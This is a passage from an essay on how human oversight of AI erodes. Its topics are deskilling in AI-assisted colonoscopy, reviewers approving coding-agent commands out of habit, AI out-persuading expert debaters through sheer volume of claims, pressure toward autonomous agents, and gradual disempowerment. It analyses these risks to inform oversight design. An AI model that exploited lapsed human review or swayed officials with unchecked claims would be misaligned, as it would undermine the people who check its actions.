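The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that this extra workload may explain the drop. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but had no data that would let them adjust for how long doctors spent inspecting the colon.

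When doctors in the study used the AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But the same pattern would appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

If the drop is real, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Doctors with decades of experience are more likely to have got used to the software's help, and looked less carefully without it, than to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like.

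A Norwegian trial found no such drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
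| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but three of them did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and those three had low detection rates. The gain disappears once the analysis allows for differences between doctors.

After the AI was removed, the experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their earlier odds, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. This interval excludes a drop as steep as the one in the Polish study, where the figure was 0.69, although the two studies used different software and counted different growths. The AI had never improved these doctors' results, so they may not have come to depend on it.

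*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The Norwegian result counts against that finding, so although loss of skill in medicine is a reasonable worry, the evidence for it is weak.

Neither colonoscopy study measured whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's errors, the skill that matters more for a reviewer. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the psychologist Nicolas Spatola summarises experiments that come closer to measuring this. Systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time than systems that supported people's own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no effect sizes, so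 it doesn't show how large the problem is. If the result holds up, though, a pilot that measures only time saved could favour the design that most weakens reviewers' ability to catch errors later.

Warnings may reduce the harm. In three experiments in a medical setting, warnings about AI errors made people less likely to pick up the AI's biases (Vicente and Matute, 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*). This is more encouraging than the evidence from pilots who knew the rule about fire messages and broke it anyway, but a warning may become less effective after people have read it many times.

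### Approving out of habit

Coding agents provide unusually good data on approval because the software can log every request. A coding agent writes and runs programs for a user, and in its cautious setting it asks permission before each command. In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on its coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 past sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

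Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Its report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that manual approval is the default, so some users may just be switching to the setting they always wanted. People who never came to trust the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

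Users approve 97% of the software's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't show how carefully they review, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer and someone who rejects 3% at random would both approve 97%. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they haven't stopped reading altogether. Plans are a better use of their attention because they come up less often and users usually have an opinion about them.

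To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

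The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so adding a person after the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check caught and 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the errors a good checker misses are also hard for people to see.

Anthropic was testing its own product to justify making the automated check the default, which it did for individual and team plans in August 2026. The testers had nothing at stake, and someone looking after their own company's database would probably read more carefully. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been clicking fastest from the start. Even so, 13.6% is low enough to suggest that much of the 97% comes from lost attention. Earned trust may be the cause, because people stop reading requests that have nearly always been harmless.

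*SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses an independent dataset of logs from coding agent users, found more pushback. Users interrupted or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, and did so about as often in sessions where they left all the writing to the agent. But the code from those sessions introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote alone. The projects may have differed in other ways. Still, users can easily notice a broken button and complain about it, while a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

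Supervision can also wear people out. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding agreed more strongly that they had approved code they didn't fully understand. The survey also asked what would make developers grant an agent more autonomy, and 59% of the responses mentioned limits on what it could do, a clear view of its actions, or a way to undo them. A user with those protections doesn't have to catch every mistake in advance.

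*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rightly concludes that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the organisation's policy gives it. It recommends testing whether reviewers still notice materially wrong proposals as they get used to the work. A single test in the first week would mostly measure their attention before approving had become a habit.

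### A system that argues

An adviser can steer a decision through its choice of evidence, as in the model of a warning that is right half the time. A language model can also steer it by arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to.

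The AI systems moved people about 13 points further towards the proposal than a neutral chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points, even though they chose the topics, did paid research and could win up to £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by about 4 points.

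The AI seems to have won by writing more and faster. It typically replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. How strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

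In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

These results may not apply to an official deciding whether to order an evacuation. She knows the subject, can consult colleagues and will have to defend her choice, whereas the participants risked at most a pound. The participants also didn't know their persuaders, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. A city wouldn't normally give its flood software that instruction. But knowledge gave only limited protection, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

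When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. The fading is reassuring for elections that are months away, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide the same day. She may also consult the same system every day, and the experiments didn't test repeated persuasion on one subject.

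The result about volume probably transfers best to other settings, because the AI made an average of 37 factual claims per conversation, and an official with ten minutes can't check that many. A city could limit its software to a few claims, each with a source. The official would lose some useful information, and the system might still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

### Tools against agents

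In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended advisory systems in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. His example was Google Maps, which displays a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. A "tool" and an "agent" can make the same calculation of which action best serves a goal, but the agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it along with its likely results and the alternatives.

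Karnofsky argues that finding a good action can be separated from having the power to take it. If so, people could have nearly all the benefit of a very capable system and still stop a plan that looked wrong. This works well for drivers, who can see that a bridge is closed, but less well for a minister looking at the projected effects of an untried policy, who may have no way to recognise a bad plan.

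The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents will outcompete tools because they are faster and cheaper, since they don't have to wait for a person, and because they will become more intelligent, since a system that can act can choose which data to collect, run its own experiments and learn from the results. A coding agent, for example, can run a program and fix it when it fails, while a system that only suggests code has to wait for someone to report the failure.

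The pressure to drop the human check also grows as systems get faster. If the software takes $a$ minutes over a task and a person takes $r$ minutes to check it, dropping the check speeds up the work by a factor of

$$\frac{a+r}{a} = 1 + \frac{r}{a}$$

When a task takes an hour of work and a six-minute human check, dropping the check increases speed by only 10%. If better software cuts the work to six minutes and the check still takes six, dropping the check doubles the speed.

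Anthropic reports that business users of its automated check complete about 25% more code changes than others. They may have been more productive to begin with, but a software company could easily read that figure as the output lost by asking for permission.

Gwern's argument is strongest where many organisations do the same work and customers can switch. It applies much less to a city, which won't go out of business if its mayor takes an hour to read the forecast. Laws and insurers can also make human review worthwhile, and an agent that deletes a customer's database may lose more money than it saved. Anthropic itself still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

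*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a way to keep very capable systems from becoming agents. The proposed "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain data, then answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. It would have no goals in the world, and its developers wouldn't train it to imitate or please people, so it should be less likely to flatter or manipulate an official than a chatbot trained on users' approval.

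The proposal also partly answers Gwern. A Scientist AI wouldn't need to outcompete agents, because it could check their actions at machine speed and block any whose estimated probability of harm was above a set limit. However, somebody would still have to define harm and choose the limit, much as somebody has to choose the value of a life in the evacuation formula.

Such a system would also be easy to turn into an agent. A programmer could ask it which action would most probably achieve a goal, carry out the answer automatically, and repeat. The design therefore removes one source of danger, but only as long as the people who control the system leave it as it is, and competition gives them a reason to change it.

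### Losing influence without a handover

In each of these arguments, a person or company decides at some point to let the software act. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any such moment. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, one sensible replacement at a time, organisations have less need to respond to what people want. People could still vote and sign off on decisions but have less and less influence over what happens.

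The changes would also reinforce each other. A company that depends more on AI than on staff would have reason to lobby for laws that suit it, and the government would have reason to listen if it collected more tax from AI companies than from workers.

Claude Code is a small example of how control can shift in steps. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used it from the command line had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Each rule saves its author a few clicks, so about half of these users could give up some control one at a time, without anyone making that decision for the whole group.

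Critics can reply that people would notice they were losing influence. If AI systems do what their users want, a voter or shareholder could also get excellent advice from one about whether this was happening and what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is that noticing isn't enough, because a company that goes back to slower human decisions may lose its customers to a competitor that keeps relying on AI.

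The evidence so far is mixed. Kentucky's judges went back to their old habits after the state introduced a risk score, and Amsterdam dropped its fraud model. But neither system was clearly better than the people it advised, so these cases offer little evidence about what happens when a system is clearly better. The pressure the argument describes is plausible, but its forecast of where that pressure leads is much more speculative.

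### When AI helps with the checking

Better systems could also make people better reviewers. Mansoor's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* describes a four-week study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 67 participants judged whether pairs of news headlines and images were real. Talking to a chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points, according to the MIT Media Lab. But the study suggests that relying on the chatbot can weaken people's ability to spot false news without it. An official who always has such help might accept that loss, as long as the help doesn't fail at the same time as the system she is checking.

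Two systems that argue with each other may be safer than one that advises. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about a story they couldn't read, after two language models had argued for opposite answers. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without that help. But one debater was always defending the correct answer, and the story contained the evidence. Both of these conditions might be missing in a debate about a lockdown that hasn't been tried before.

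Companies can test AI reviewers on their own past mistakes. OpenAI describes how the software company Datadog reconstructed code changes that had contributed to earlier incidents and had the coding agent Codex review each one. This is a good test of whether a reviewer finds real errors, but it can't measure false alarms, because every change had contributed to an incident. False alarms matter a lot here because Datadog's engineers had ignored earlier tools when so many of their suggestions were shallow or irrelevant.

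An automated check can also give people a smaller, more suspicious set of cases to read, as the Swedish breast screening trial did for radiologists. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 commands are dangerous, and that a check flags 89 of them along with 1% of the harmless ones (the rates of danger and false alarms are invented). About one in twelve of the 1,088 flagged commands is dangerous, compared with one in a thousand of all commands, so a person who reads only the flagged ones has much more reason to stay alert. The 11 dangerous commands that the check misses run without anyone seeing them.
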